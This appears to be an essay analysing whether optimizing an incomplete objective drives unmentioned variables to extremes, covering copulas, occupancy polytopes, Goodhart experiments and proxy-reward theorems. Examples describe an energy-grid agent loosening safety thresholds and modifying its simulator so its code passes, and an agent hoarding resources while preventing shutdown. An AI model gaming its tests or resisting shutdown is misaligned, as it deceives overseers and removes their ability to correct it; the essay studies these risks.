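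Percentiles depend only on ranks, so they stay the same when each variable is replaced with an increasing function of itself, even though this can alter Mahalanobis distance. Statisticians describe the dependence between variables by a *copula*, which also uses only ranks, and *Vector copulas* (2020) explains that these replacements leave it unchanged. Mixing the variables linearly preserves Mahalanobis distance but can alter ranks and generally changes the copula.

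With one variable, a measure of rarity can be unaffected by every continuous invertible change of variable. Such a change must be increasing or decreasing throughout, so the smaller of the two shares of the distribution on either side of a value stays the same. With two or more variables, Le Lan and Dinh's exchange of points rules out a useful measure of this kind wherever the density is positive throughout a convex region. Their change leaves the distribution as it was but moves a typical point to where an outlying one used to be. An unaffected measure that depended only on the point and the distribution would have to give both points the same score. The same is true of any two interior points, so the measure could not distinguish the centre from the tail. A measure that does distinguish them has to use something besides the distribution, such as a restricted list of variables or a set of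 events that someone has chosen as important.

### Unusual outcomes and bad ones

People who agree on a distribution over world states and on an event will agree on how rare the event is, even if they describe the world with different variables. The council and the treasurer will assign the same probability to "parks get less than a tenth of the budget", even though the treasurer has to write it as a condition on the total and the gap. Defining extreme as rare therefore gives the corner-solution argument a premise that means the same thing to both of them, but it makes the argument's last step, from extreme to bad, harder to defend.

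For most of recorded history, a year without a single case of smallpox anywhere would have been extraordinary. Since the disease was eradicated, every year has been like that. Whether such a year is unusual therefore depends on the reference period, since it is extremely rare by the standards of earlier centuries and normal by those of the past few decades. Rarity also doesn't indicate harm, because smallpox was terrible even when it was common, and the world is much better without it.

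The argument about precise targets links unusual conditions to bad outcomes, because human life depends on some conditions staying within narrow ranges. Suppose there are 500 such conditions, and a random disturbance gives each an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving its range. The probability that all of them stay within range is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1 per cent. But optimizers change things for reasons rather than at random, which weakens the argument. If a carpenter somehow measured a plank to the width of an atom, the precision would be unheard of in carpentry, but the result would be a harmless number on paper. Getting that number might still be dangerous, depending on what the carpenter had to do.

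## From decision vectors to world states

A carpenter controls the width of a plank only indirectly, by guiding a saw, and the width also depends on the blade and the wood. Likewise, any agent that acts on the world sets only its actions, and the world turns them into outcomes. Most of the examples so far have skipped this step by letting the optimizer choose the outcome directly.

A decision vector a leads to a world state g(a). The *reachable set* contains all the world states that the agent's available actions can bring about. Even if nobody changes the variables used to describe a and g(a), either can be extreme when the other is not.

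### Dials and outcomes

Suppose a farmer can open an irrigation valve by any amount a from 0 to 1, and the crop yield, as a share of the best possible harvest, is 4a(1 − a). The crop dies from lack of water at a = 0 and from flooding at a = 1. The best setting, a = 0.5, is in the middle of the valve's range, but it puts the yield at its maximum of 1. The amount of straw left in the field rises with the yield, so it is also at its maximum, even though the farmer's objective does not include straw.

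The opposite happens in a laundry drying room that has a heater and a cooler. The heater drives water out of the clothes, and the cooler condenses it out of the air. Let h and c be their power settings, each from 0 to 1, and suppose the temperature in degrees is 20 + 10(h − c) and the drying speed is h + c. An optimizer that maximizes only drying speed turns both machines to full power, so the decision vector is (1, 1), a corner of the square of possible settings. The temperature, which is not part of the objective, is 20 degrees, the middle of its range from 10 to 30.

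The reachable combinations of temperature and drying speed form a diamond, as the council's changes in spending do, and the optimizer's outcome is one of the diamond's corners.

In the drying room, the map from settings to outcomes is linear and invertible, so it takes boundary points to boundary points. The irrigation map, by contrast, takes an interior setting to the edge of what is reachable. Suppose the map g is smooth, with as many dials as outcome variables, and let J(a) be the matrix of its partial derivatives at an interior setting a. If J(a) is invertible, the inverse function theorem implies that small turns of the dials can move the outcome a little way in any direction, so the outcome is in the interior of the reachable set. An interior setting can therefore produce a boundary outcome only where J(a) *loses rank*, meaning that its determinant is zero and small turns of the dials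 in some direction have no first-order effect on the outcome.

The derivative of 4a(1 − a) is 4 − 8a, which is zero at the best setting, a = 0.5. But a zero derivative does not guarantee that an outcome is at the boundary of its range. For example, (a − 0.5)³ also has a zero derivative at a = 0.5, but its value there is in the middle of its range.

A robot arm gives a two-dimensional example. The arm has two segments, each a metre long, a shoulder that turns from −90 to 90 degrees and an elbow that bends from −150 to 150. With the shoulder at angle θ and the elbow at angle φ, the hand is at

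(cos θ + cos(θ + φ), sin θ + sin(θ + φ)),

and the determinant of J works out to be sin φ. It is zero only when the elbow is straight, since the elbow cannot fold back completely. If the robot has to reach as far forward as it can, the best setting is θ = 0 and φ = 0, so both joints are in the middle of their ranges. The hand is 2 metres out, on the boundary of the reachable set. Its height, which the objective does not mention, is 0, halfway between −2 and 2.

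In practice, an agent controls far fewer variables than the world contains. If it controls two, and they act smoothly, the world states it can reach form at most a two-dimensional surface. In a space with more dimensions, every point on that surface is a boundary point of the reachable set. Adding the unspent share as a third variable likewise made every budget a boundary point.

### Sequences of decisions

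A farmer who adjusts the valve every day chooses a plan for responding to the weather rather than a single setting. The standard model of such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, and the probability of each next situation given the current situation and action. It also specifies the probability of starting in each situation and the reward for each action in each situation. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Textbooks call the situations "states", but each one describes only a moment, whereas a world state as used here is a complete history.

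A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy is *deterministic* if it always takes the same action in the same situation.

Suppose a room can be at 17, 20 or 23 degrees, and in each period a thermostat can heat, cool or stay off. Heating raises the temperature by one step unless it is already 23, cooling lowers it by one step unless it is already 17, and staying off leaves it unchanged. With γ = 0.9, each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, so the weights of all periods sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

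Linear programming does not apply to the probabilities in a policy, because the expected reward is not a linear function of them. Suppose the room starts at 17 degrees and the thermostat heats it with probability p in each period and otherwise stays off. The expected discounted time at 17 degrees is 1/(0.1 + 0.9p). This is 10 if p is 0, about 1.8 if p is 0.5 and 1 if p is 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 therefore reduces this time by about ten times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1.

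A change of variables removes the curve, as Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*. Instead of the probabilities in the policy, the new variables record how often each action happens in each situation, with discounting. For situation s and action b,

η(s, b) = Σ γᵗ · P(situation s and action b occur at time t),

where the sum runs over all times t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The list of these numbers is the policy's *occupancy measure*. The thermostat has three situations and three actions, so its occupancy measure has nine entries, which add up to 10. If R(s, b) is the reward for taking action b in situation s, the expected total reward is the sum of η(s, b) · R(s, b) over all nine entries. That is a linear function of η, because the rewards are fixed numbers.

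The possible occupancy measures also have flat sides. No entry can be negative, and for each situation s′ the entries have to balance:

Σ η(s′, b) = μ(s′) + γ Σ η(s, b) · τ(s, b, s′).

The sum on the left is over actions b, and the sum on the right is over all pairs of s and b. Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and τ(s, b, s′) is the probability that action b in situation s leads to s′. Under this equation, the agent can be in a situation only because it started there or because an earlier action led there. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) give the proof that every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*. Conversely, every nonnegative solution belongs to some policy, which we can recover by dividing each η(s, b) by the total for its situation. In situations the agent never reaches, the policy can choose any action.

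The equations and inequalities are linear and the entries have a fixed total, so the set of occupancy measures is a polytope. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, and by the vertex theorem at least one best policy corresponds to a vertex.

### Why the vertices come from deterministic policies

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that every occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. If a policy randomizes in some situations that the agent reaches, they choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the original policy also uses, and subtract the largest multiple of its occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative. This reduces at least one positive entry to zero. After rescaling, the remainder is the occupancy measure of a policy that randomizes over fewer actions.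 Repeating the step eventually leaves only deterministic policies. A vertex cannot lie strictly between other points, so every vertex is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy.

The thermostat that tosses a fair coin at 17 degrees heats on heads and stays off on tails. Its occupancy measure is a weighted average of the measures for always heating at 17 degrees and never heating there, with weights of 10/11 and 1/11. The weights are unequal because a policy that never heats would spend ten times as long in the cold as one that always does. So a policy whose action probabilities are halfway between those of two others need not have an occupancy measure halfway between theirs.

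Conversely, every deterministic policy gives a vertex. Suppose its occupancy measure were an average of two others. Occupancy measures have no negative entries that could cancel out in the average, so neither of the other two policies could use an action that the deterministic policy never takes. All three policies would then take the same actions in every situation they reach, so their occupancy measures would be identical. Two deterministic policies share a vertex if they differ only in situations that the agent never reaches, a complication that *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) works out for problems with a fixed end.

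In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) study agents that optimize long-run averages instead of discounted totals. There, too, the vertices are the deterministic policies, and two neighbouring vertices differ in what the agent does in exactly one situation. Moving from one vertex to the next might change only whether the agent cools the room when it is at 23 degrees.

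### A thermostat at a corner

Suppose the room is equally likely to start at each of the three temperatures, and the thermostat receives a reward of 1 for every period that begins at 20 degrees. The best policy is to heat at 17 degrees, stay off at 20 and cool at 23. Only three of the nine entries in its occupancy measure are nonzero: 1/3 for heating at 17, 1/3 for cooling at 23, and 28/3 for staying off at 20. No other policy does as well, so the optimum is a single vertex.

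At that vertex, the room reaches 20 degrees within one period and stays there. The discounted average temperature ranges from about 17.4 degrees, if the thermostat always cools, to about 22.6, if it always heats, and the optimal average is exactly 20. The optimizer has therefore chosen a corner of the feasible set that keeps the temperature in the middle of its range.

The objective in this example includes temperature, so the result is not yet a test of Russell's claim. If the thermostat instead has to save electricity and loses 1 for every period in which it heats or cools, the best policy is to stay off at every temperature. The room then stays at its starting temperature, which averages 20 degrees. If the thermostat earned a reward for using the heater, it would heat constantly and the room would end at 23 degrees, as Russell's claim suggests. All of these policies are deterministic,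 so each is at a corner. The temperature depends on which corner has the highest reward.

With three temperatures and three actions, there are 27 deterministic policies. Since the room may start at any temperature, these policies give 27 different vertices, and only a few produce the highest or lowest average temperature. The proportion can be far smaller. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) uses a construction in which taking one action instead of another adds a different power of two to the total in each situation, so every deterministic policy gives a different total. With ten such situations, only two of the 1,024 vertices give the highest or lowest total.

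In general, a variable such as average temperature is a projection of the occupancy polytope, which discards most of the nine numbers. Luo and Pappas prove that every vertex of the projection comes from a vertex of the polytope, but that a vertex of the polytope can map to any point in the projection, including its interior. A policy at a corner of the polytope therefore doesn't necessarily produce an extreme outcome.

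### Every certain outcome is a corner

An even simpler polytope shows that a corner need not represent an extreme temperature. If an agent chooses among lotteries over the three temperatures, each lottery is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible lists form a triangle. Its corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which represent certainty of 17, 20 and 23 degrees respectively. If the agent maximizes the expected value of some score, its objective is linear in the probabilities, so at least one optimum is a corner.

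But *every* certain outcome is a corner of the triangle. With any number of outcomes, each certain outcome is still a vertex of the set of lotteries over them, whether it is last year's budget, a quiet afternoon or a world full of paperclips. So if an optimizer chooses a vertex, we learn only that it didn't choose a gamble. The variables at the ends of their ranges are the probabilities, which are 0 or 1 for any certain outcome, whether or not an optimizer chose it.

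Some goals are best met by a randomized policy. Milosevic and Scherf discuss objectives that are not linear in the occupancy measure, such as asking an agent to explore by spreading its time as evenly as possible over all situations and actions. The optimum for that goal is not at a corner, because a deterministic policy never tries most of the actions. In an example from Luo and Pappas, sending more messages wears out a device faster and faster. The costs of the best policy may then lie inside a face of the set of achievable costs, in which case the agent has to mix several deterministic policies to reach them.

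### The 2023 experiments on proxy rewards

Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry to study Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They asked how often an agent ends up with less of the true reward as it optimizes a proxy reward harder.

They generated many small artificial environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares (some with a cliff), branching trees, and worlds of up to 512 situations with random transitions. For each environment, they drew a true reward and another reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimized each proxy with increasing pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly perfect optimization, and recorded the true reward along the way. In 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points, the true reward rose at first but ended below its peak.

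The proposed explanation involves the boundary of the polytope. From a random policy in the interior, moving in the direction that increases the proxy fastest also increases the true reward, as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. Any later turn may do the same. In an example with two situations and two actions, an agent that pursues a proxy farther from the true reward turns at the boundary and ends at a different corner than it would with a closer proxy.

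This supports Russell's worry about incomplete goals, but it is not evidence that unmentioned variables become extreme. The experiments measured true reward, not whether anything in the environments reached an end of its range. The proxies were also blends with random rewards rather than objectives that left out something important. Full optimization leads to a corner whether or not the true reward falls on the way, so the agent was also heading for one in the other 80.7 per cent of cases, where the true reward was never higher than at the end. A rule for stopping early, designed for the worst case, prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3 per cent figure depends on the mix of environments and rewards sampled, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies go wrong.

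The explanation also depends on the choice of variables, because the steepest path does. Suppose the proxy is x + y and the true reward is 2y − x. In these units, the steepest path raises x and y equally, so the true reward rises at first. If we measure y in units a thousand times smaller, the steepest path raises almost nothing but x, and the true reward falls from the start. The best state for the proxy is the same either way. Occupancy measures have a natural choice of units, since every entry counts visits, but we can measure the distance between policies in other ways. Milosevic and Scherf argue that this choice affects how quickly and stably an algorithm learns.

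### Caution and states that an agent cannot undo

The online dispute over *AGI is likely to be cautious* is about whether any of this reasoning applies to an agent in the real world. The essay describes a very capable agent trying to make as many paperclips as possible, and argues that unmentioned variables are likely to become extreme only if the agent knows its environment perfectly. A real agent would have to consider physics it has not discovered, or distant rivals who might notice its factories and destroy them. It would therefore gather knowledge before doing anything irreversible, and make paperclips only from resources it could safely spare.

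The commenter who called Russell's claim a result of optimization theory objected that the essay doesn't show why caution would be optimal, or whether searching for information would push variables to extremes. The essayist expected that no result like the textbook ones existed for agents that have to act step by step, because agents cannot set the state of the world freely.

Finding the best policy in a Markov decision process is a linear program, and the best policy can be deterministic, which makes it a vertex. This holds even when some changes are irreversible. If the Earth is inside a black hole, every action leads back to that same state, and the flow equations apply to it as they do to any other. Uncertainty also fits, at least in simple cases. Suppose the agent assigns a probability to each of finitely many possible environments and has a fixed number of periods in which to act. If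 we count everything it has observed so far as part of the state, the problem becomes an ordinary, though much larger, Markov decision process. The best plan for exploring and then acting can again be deterministic, and so a vertex.

But the theorem does not establish what the commenter needs. It places an optimal policy at a corner of the set of occupancy measures, and the thermostat example shows that the temperature can stay in the middle at such a corner. Russell's claim does not follow from the vertex theorem, so it is unsurprising that the essayist reports not finding it in a standard textbook on convex optimization.

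Suppose an agent can clear a forest to build a factory. There is a 60 per cent chance that the ground is firm, in which case the factory is worth 10. Otherwise the ground is a swamp, the factory sinks, and the agent loses 20. A survey costs 1 and reveals which it is. Clearing the forest immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Surveying first and building only on firm ground has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. So caution can be the best policy even for an agent that doesn't care about trees, which answers part of the commenter's objection.

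However, the forest still disappears completely 60 per cent of the time, only a little later. If the survey requires cutting down half the trees, the agent's calculation does not change, because its objective does not include trees. Half the forest is then lost even on swampy ground. Another commenter gave a larger example, in which an agent might use a sizeable part of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope, while preventing people from shutting the agent down. Gathering information can therefore do the damage that caution was supposed to prevent. The extent of the damage depends on what the agent needs to learn and how it can learn it, and neither the essay nor the vertex theorem settles that.

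The essay concedes much of this. It predicts that the paperclip factories will eventually be built, and it suggests that a cautious agent might not regard killing everyone as irreversible if it had stored enough human DNA. A commenter added that unbreakable control of the Earth would not be extreme by cosmic standards.

The essayist also suspected that extreme values are more often irreversible than moderate ones, but admitted that the connection was too vague to rely on. There are simple exceptions. Stirring milk into coffee leaves every part of the cup with the same moderate share of milk, but more stirring will not separate the two. A full reservoir has its water level at the top of its range, but opening a gate lowers it. Still, reversibility has the advantage over extremeness that it does not depend on how we describe the world. Whether an agent's actions can return the world to an earlier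 state is a fact about the states and actions involved, whatever numbers we attach to them.

### Neural network weights

A different objection to Russell's claim that unspecified variables go to extremes comes from an answer in the Alignment Forum thread *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?* According to the answer, the claim is largely false for neural networks, because most of their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not become very large in either direction. With one standard way of setting the initial weights, the average change in a weight during training approaches zero as the network gets wider. The answer lists exceptions, such as some weights in the layers that rescale a network's internal signals, which can grow into the hundreds.

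A trained network with unremarkable weights is a counterexample to the claim that optimization always produces extreme numbers. But the weights are the decision vector of the training process, and they don't describe the world in which the network acts. The same unremarkable weights could belong to a network that keeps a room at 20 degrees or to one that overheats it.

Small changes in weights can also add up to a large change in behaviour. Suppose a network's output is the sum of a million weights, divided by 1,000. If each weight rises by 0.001, the sum rises by 1,000 and the output rises by 1. In a wider network, each weight could change even less for the same effect.

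The setting also differs from Russell's because his claim is about variables that the objective leaves out, whereas a network's performance generally depends on all its weights. In addition, training usually sets no hard limits on the weights, so the theorems about boundaries do not apply.

Whether a weight is large depends partly on how we describe the network. Many networks contain units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we multiply the weight leading into such a unit by 1,000 and divide the weight leading out of it by 1,000, weights of 0.5 and 2 become 500 and 0.002. The network still computes the same function, so its effects on the world don't change. The sizes of the weights are therefore no better a guide to whether an outcome is extreme than the treasurer's totals and gaps.

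The same answer also uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to argue that heavily optimizing a network for an objective need not produce a network that pursues that objective through its actions. Its developers trained GPT-3 intensively to predict text, but if someone asks it to choose its own training material, it does not pick the text that is easiest to predict. In such cases, the corner-solution argument has to start from whatever the network does pursue, and the training objective may be a poor guide to that.

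## Restating the argument by trade-offs and losses

An agent with an incomplete goal can harm people without pushing anything to a limit, simply by giving up something they value for a little more of what it wants. Rohin Shah's summary of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, makes both this point and Russell's. Shah writes that an omitted feature usually ends at an extreme value, and adds that the AI moves the resources that supported the feature elsewhere. He presents the remark about resources as a detail, but it is easier to defend than the claim about extreme values, because it describes what the AI does rather than the value a variable ends at.

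### The assumptions behind the shared-cost theorem

In Neth's statement of the model, a state is a list of *features*, such as happiness and beauty. The main theorem assumes that:

Neth points out that the proof does not use the true utility, so it also covers a proxy that is merely correlated with what people value. Suppose a university cares about the quality of research but maximizes citations, and both take researchers' time. Quality and citations may have risen together for decades, but if the assumptions hold, maximizing citations still drives quality to its minimum.

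The assumptions still hold if we replace each feature with a continuous increasing function of itself. The cost and the proxy still rise with the same features, and each floor becomes a new fixed floor. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither can be below zero. Replacing them with H = 2^x and B = 2^y moves both floors to 1. An optimizer that maximizes happiness reaches H = 19 and B = 1, so beauty is still at its floor.

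The same reviewer wondered whether the paper's results were only linear results in distorted coordinates, but guessed that this was not quite true. Neth's example supports the guess. Using H and B as coordinates makes the limit straight, but the true utility x + y becomes log₂(HB), which is still curved. If the true utility were also linear in H and B, at least one best state would be a corner of the triangle, so optimizing even a perfect goal could leave a feature at its minimum.

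### One loss in two descriptions

Mixing the features can break the assumptions. In Neth's example, the true utility is happiness plus beauty (x + y), the proxy is happiness alone (x), and the world starts at (3, 3) with a true utility of 6. The cost there is 8 + 8 = 16, which is below the limit, so the optimizer can raise happiness to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, and the true utility rises to 6.58. After that, more happiness requires less beauty. At (4, 2) the true utility is back to 6, and the optimizer ends at about (4.25, 0), where it is 4.25. Reducing beauty from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08 units of happiness.

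The model does not specify a route, so the optimizer might sacrifice beauty sooner, but it would end at the same state, where true utility is well below its maximum of about 6.64.

One of the council's clerks described the same states by x and the total w = x + y. The cost limit then becomes 2^x + 2^(w − x) ≤ 20, and the floor under beauty becomes w ≥ x. The proxy is still x, but the unmentioned variable is now w. The optimizer ends at x = 4.25 and w = 4.25. Since w ranges from 0 to 6.64 on the feasible set, it ends about 64 per cent of the way up its range, far from its minimum. The true utility has still fallen from 6 to 4.25.

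The theorem does not apply in the new description because the minimum value of w depends on happiness. w can be 0 only when happiness is 0, and when happiness is 4.25, w must be at least 4.25. The proof requires lowering the unmentioned feature slightly while holding the others fixed, but here that would push beauty below zero.

The assumption about cost also fails. Raising x with w fixed replaces some beauty with happiness, which *lowers* the cost when beauty is much higher than happiness. For example, going from (1, 4) to (2, 3) reduces the cost from 18 to 12.

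In this example, rescaling or reordering the features leaves each one with a floor that does not depend on the others. Any other invertible linear change mixes the features, and even slight mixing makes at least one floor depend on the other features. The theorem is therefore a claim about the features the modeller chose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell choose things that people value and always want more of. That choice is sensible, but it comes from what people want and is not determined by the set of feasible states.

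### When is it bad to minimize the unmentioned features?

Even in the original features, the theorem does not show that the final state is bad. Neth examines three additional conditions that might support that conclusion.

*Compactness* is the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other theorem. It means that if we ignore the floors, the states within the cost limit that reach any given level of true utility form a bounded set that contains its boundary. Roughly, going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Neth gives a harmless case in which the condition fails. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Moving a unit from x to y raises the true utility by 1, so people would want x driven to its floor anyway.

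Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It does not guarantee harm, because a floor can stop the optimizer early enough, as it does in his example when the world starts at (2, 2). It also rules out every true utility that has a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with

1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))),

which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Every state now has a utility of at least 0. The set of states that reach level 0 therefore contains everything the cost limit allows, however low a feature goes, and Compactness fails. Yet the optimizer behaves exactly as before, and people rank the results exactly as before.

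Neth prefers two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best feasible state, some unmentioned feature is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy drives all those features to their floors, so its optimum cannot be a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned feature is above its floor at the start, and that the starting state is better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor. Maximizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the world starts at (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25. It fails if the world starts at (2, 2), where the true utility is 4.

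Each condition survives some changes to the utility scale:

| Condition | What it implies about maximizing the proxy | Changes of the utility scale that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | True utility falls to any chosen level or below, if some unmentioned feature has a low enough floor | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Minimal Balance | The result is not a best state | Any change that keeps the same best states |
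| Actual Balance | The result is worse than the starting state | Any strictly increasing change |

Neth proves these results while holding the features, the cost, the proxy and the starting state fixed. The results concern the numbers that measure how good a state is, so they do not determine which variables should describe the state.

Both Balance conditions can fail after a change of variables. Suppose we describe each state by happiness x and by its *shortfall*, the amount by which its true utility is below 6.64. The unmentioned variable is now the shortfall, which has its lowest value, 0, at the best state, so Minimal Balance fails. Actual Balance also fails, because the state with the lowest shortfall is better than the starting state. The optimizer still goes from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0), and people are still worse off.

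### The argument without "extreme"

The harm in Neth's example can be stated without mentioning features or floors: *every state that maximizes the proxy is worse than the starting state*. This claim compares world states by how good they are, so changing the variables that describe them does not affect whether it is true. Strictly increasing changes of the utility scale do not affect it either. The claim covers every maximizing state because several may tie, and different search methods might choose different ones.

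A trade-off condition gives a reason for that conclusion: *for every available state that is at least as good as the starting state, some other available state scores higher on the proxy*. If this holds, no available state that is at least as good as the starting state can be the proxy's optimum. For an agent that acts on the world, the available states are the ones it can reach.

In Neth's example, the highest happiness among feasible states with a true utility of at least 6 is 4, at (4, 2). The optimizer can raise happiness to 4.25, so the condition holds and the world gets worse. If the world starts at (2, 2), the condition fails, because (4.25, 0) is better than the start and no feasible state has more happiness. The condition also fails on the diamond for a resident who cares only about parks, because the council's favourite state leaves parks spending unchanged.

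Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same step to prove that optimization eventually becomes costly. They take the state with the highest proxy value among those that reach a given level of true utility, then show that sacrificing some of a feature the proxy omits allows a state with an even higher proxy value. They use floors and shared costs to show that such a state exists, but one could show this another way in a different world.

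Neth also measures how much people lose by maximizing the proxy. The *actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the proxy's optimum, which is about 1.75 here. The *ideal proxy loss* replaces the starting state with the best feasible state, and is about 2.4. This is the most utility worth giving up to avoid using the proxy. If taking beauty into account reduced utility by 1 unit, people could maximize the true utility and end up with 5.64, more than the 4.25 they get with the proxy. If it reduced utility by 3 units, they would end up with 3.64 and would do better with the proxy.

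These amounts are the same whatever variables describe the world, but they depend on the utility scale. If we measure utility by 2^(x + y), which ranks the states identically, the start is worth 64, the proxy's optimum 19 and the best state 100. The actual loss is then 45, which is 56 per cent of the ideal loss of 81, compared with 73 per cent on the original scale. A ranking is enough to tell whether the world has become worse, but measuring how much worse requires a justified utility scale.

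### Repairs that depend on the features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest, as one remedy, making the robot keep all the unmentioned features constant. In Neth's example, a robot that starts at (3, 3) and keeps beauty at 3 can raise happiness to 3.58, which increases the true utility from 6 to 6.58.

The instruction to leave the unmentioned variable alone has a different effect if that variable is z = y + 2x. A robot that maximizes x while keeping z at its starting value of 9 ends with happiness at about 4.21 and beauty at about 0.58, so the true utility falls to 4.79. This is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee, which requires a proxy that equals the true utility whenever the unmentioned variables stay fixed. Here x fails that requirement, because with z fixed at 9 the true utility is 9 − x, which falls as x rises. But a designer would need to know how the true utility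 changes with x when z is fixed before choosing to hold z constant.

Another reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper raised a problem that the instruction has even with ordinary variables. If the proxy leaves out the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to stop its height from changing.

In the paper's other main remedy, people keep revising the proxy to cover the features they currently care about most. The paper ranks features by *sensitivity*, the slope of the true utility in a feature divided by the slope of the cost. Rescaling a feature changes both slopes by the same factor, so its sensitivity stays the same, but mixing features can change the ranking. At the state (2, 3), happiness has a sensitivity of about 0.36 and beauty about 0.18, so a proxy limited to one feature should track happiness. If we instead describe the state by x and w, x has a sensitivity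 of 0, because raising happiness with the total fixed does not change the true utility. The proxy should then track w.

### Catastrophe without features

A theory of bad outcomes does not need features. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from a list of possible outcomes instead. The true reward measures how valuable each outcome is to people. A capable agent knows its environment and maximizes a proxy reward.

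One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, even though no threshold has to reach the end of its range.

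Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two ways of acting in ignorance. An untrained robot acts without information about its environment or what people value, so it probably falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images understands its environment perfectly, but it might rearrange the whole world to suit that meaningless goal. They expect the superintelligent robot to do much more damage. They call an agent's average performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the expected performance of these two robots.

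They then prove a lower limit on how much information about people's values a safe proxy must contain. Let v be the threshold, and let q be the average value of pursuing the best uninformed goal plus half the standard deviation of that value. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over environments, for whichever outcome is easiest. The proxy must contain at least D/p bits, where

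D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

If v is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. D is divided by p because knowing one safe outcome is of little use if the agent cannot bring it about. The agent needs a list of alternatives, and it would have to go through about a million of them before finding a possible one. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a real coding agent, specifying a single outcome could take terabytes, and the list could need millions or billions of outcomes.

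Renaming or renumbering the outcomes does not affect this theorem. But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns how much people dislike a blackout on Monday learns nothing about how much they dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting the outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, and p becomes the chance of bringing about some member of a group. They argue that p could still be tiny, because the members of a group may all be possible in the same circumstances and impossible in others.

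The limit depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that a group has a million members, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is 63 per cent, and the limit falls from 4 million bits to about 6. An agent that could not produce one exact record of a year's events on the grid could probably still produce some record without a blackout. The theorem shows how a fixed goal could lead to catastrophe, but the enormous numbers depend on how little we can infer about other good outcomes from whether one is possible, and on whether others are possible when that one is not.

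Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimization can help. However few bits the proxy is allowed to contain, optimizing some proxy to a limited degree does better than acting in ignorance, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. Similarly, in Neth's example, happiness can rise from 3 to 3.58 without reducing beauty.

### Value fragility

A proxy that leaves out beauty is badly incomplete, but some writers worry even about goals that are almost right. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's claim that human value is *fragile*, meaning that a future could be worthless if it lacked just one of several things people care about. For example, an optimizer whose goal did not include an aversion to boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever.

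Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Among familiar states, a slightly wrong utility function may be closely correlated with the true one. Extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the correlation breaks down. We then learn nothing about a state's true utility from its having the highest score on the wrong function, so we should expect it to be about as good as a random state. Someone who thinks a random arrangement of matter is worthless should therefore expect the future to be worthless too.

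Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight and says it needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give part of that account. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where optimizing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* one, where it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, meaning that very large discrepancies are not so rare.

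The choice of description affects the fragility argument in two places. The first is the "random state", because the quality of a random world is undefined until someone specifies a reference distribution. For example, if people valued van Fraassen's cubes, which have sides of up to 2 feet, by side length, the average cube would be worth 1 if all lengths were equally likely, but 1.5 if all volumes were.

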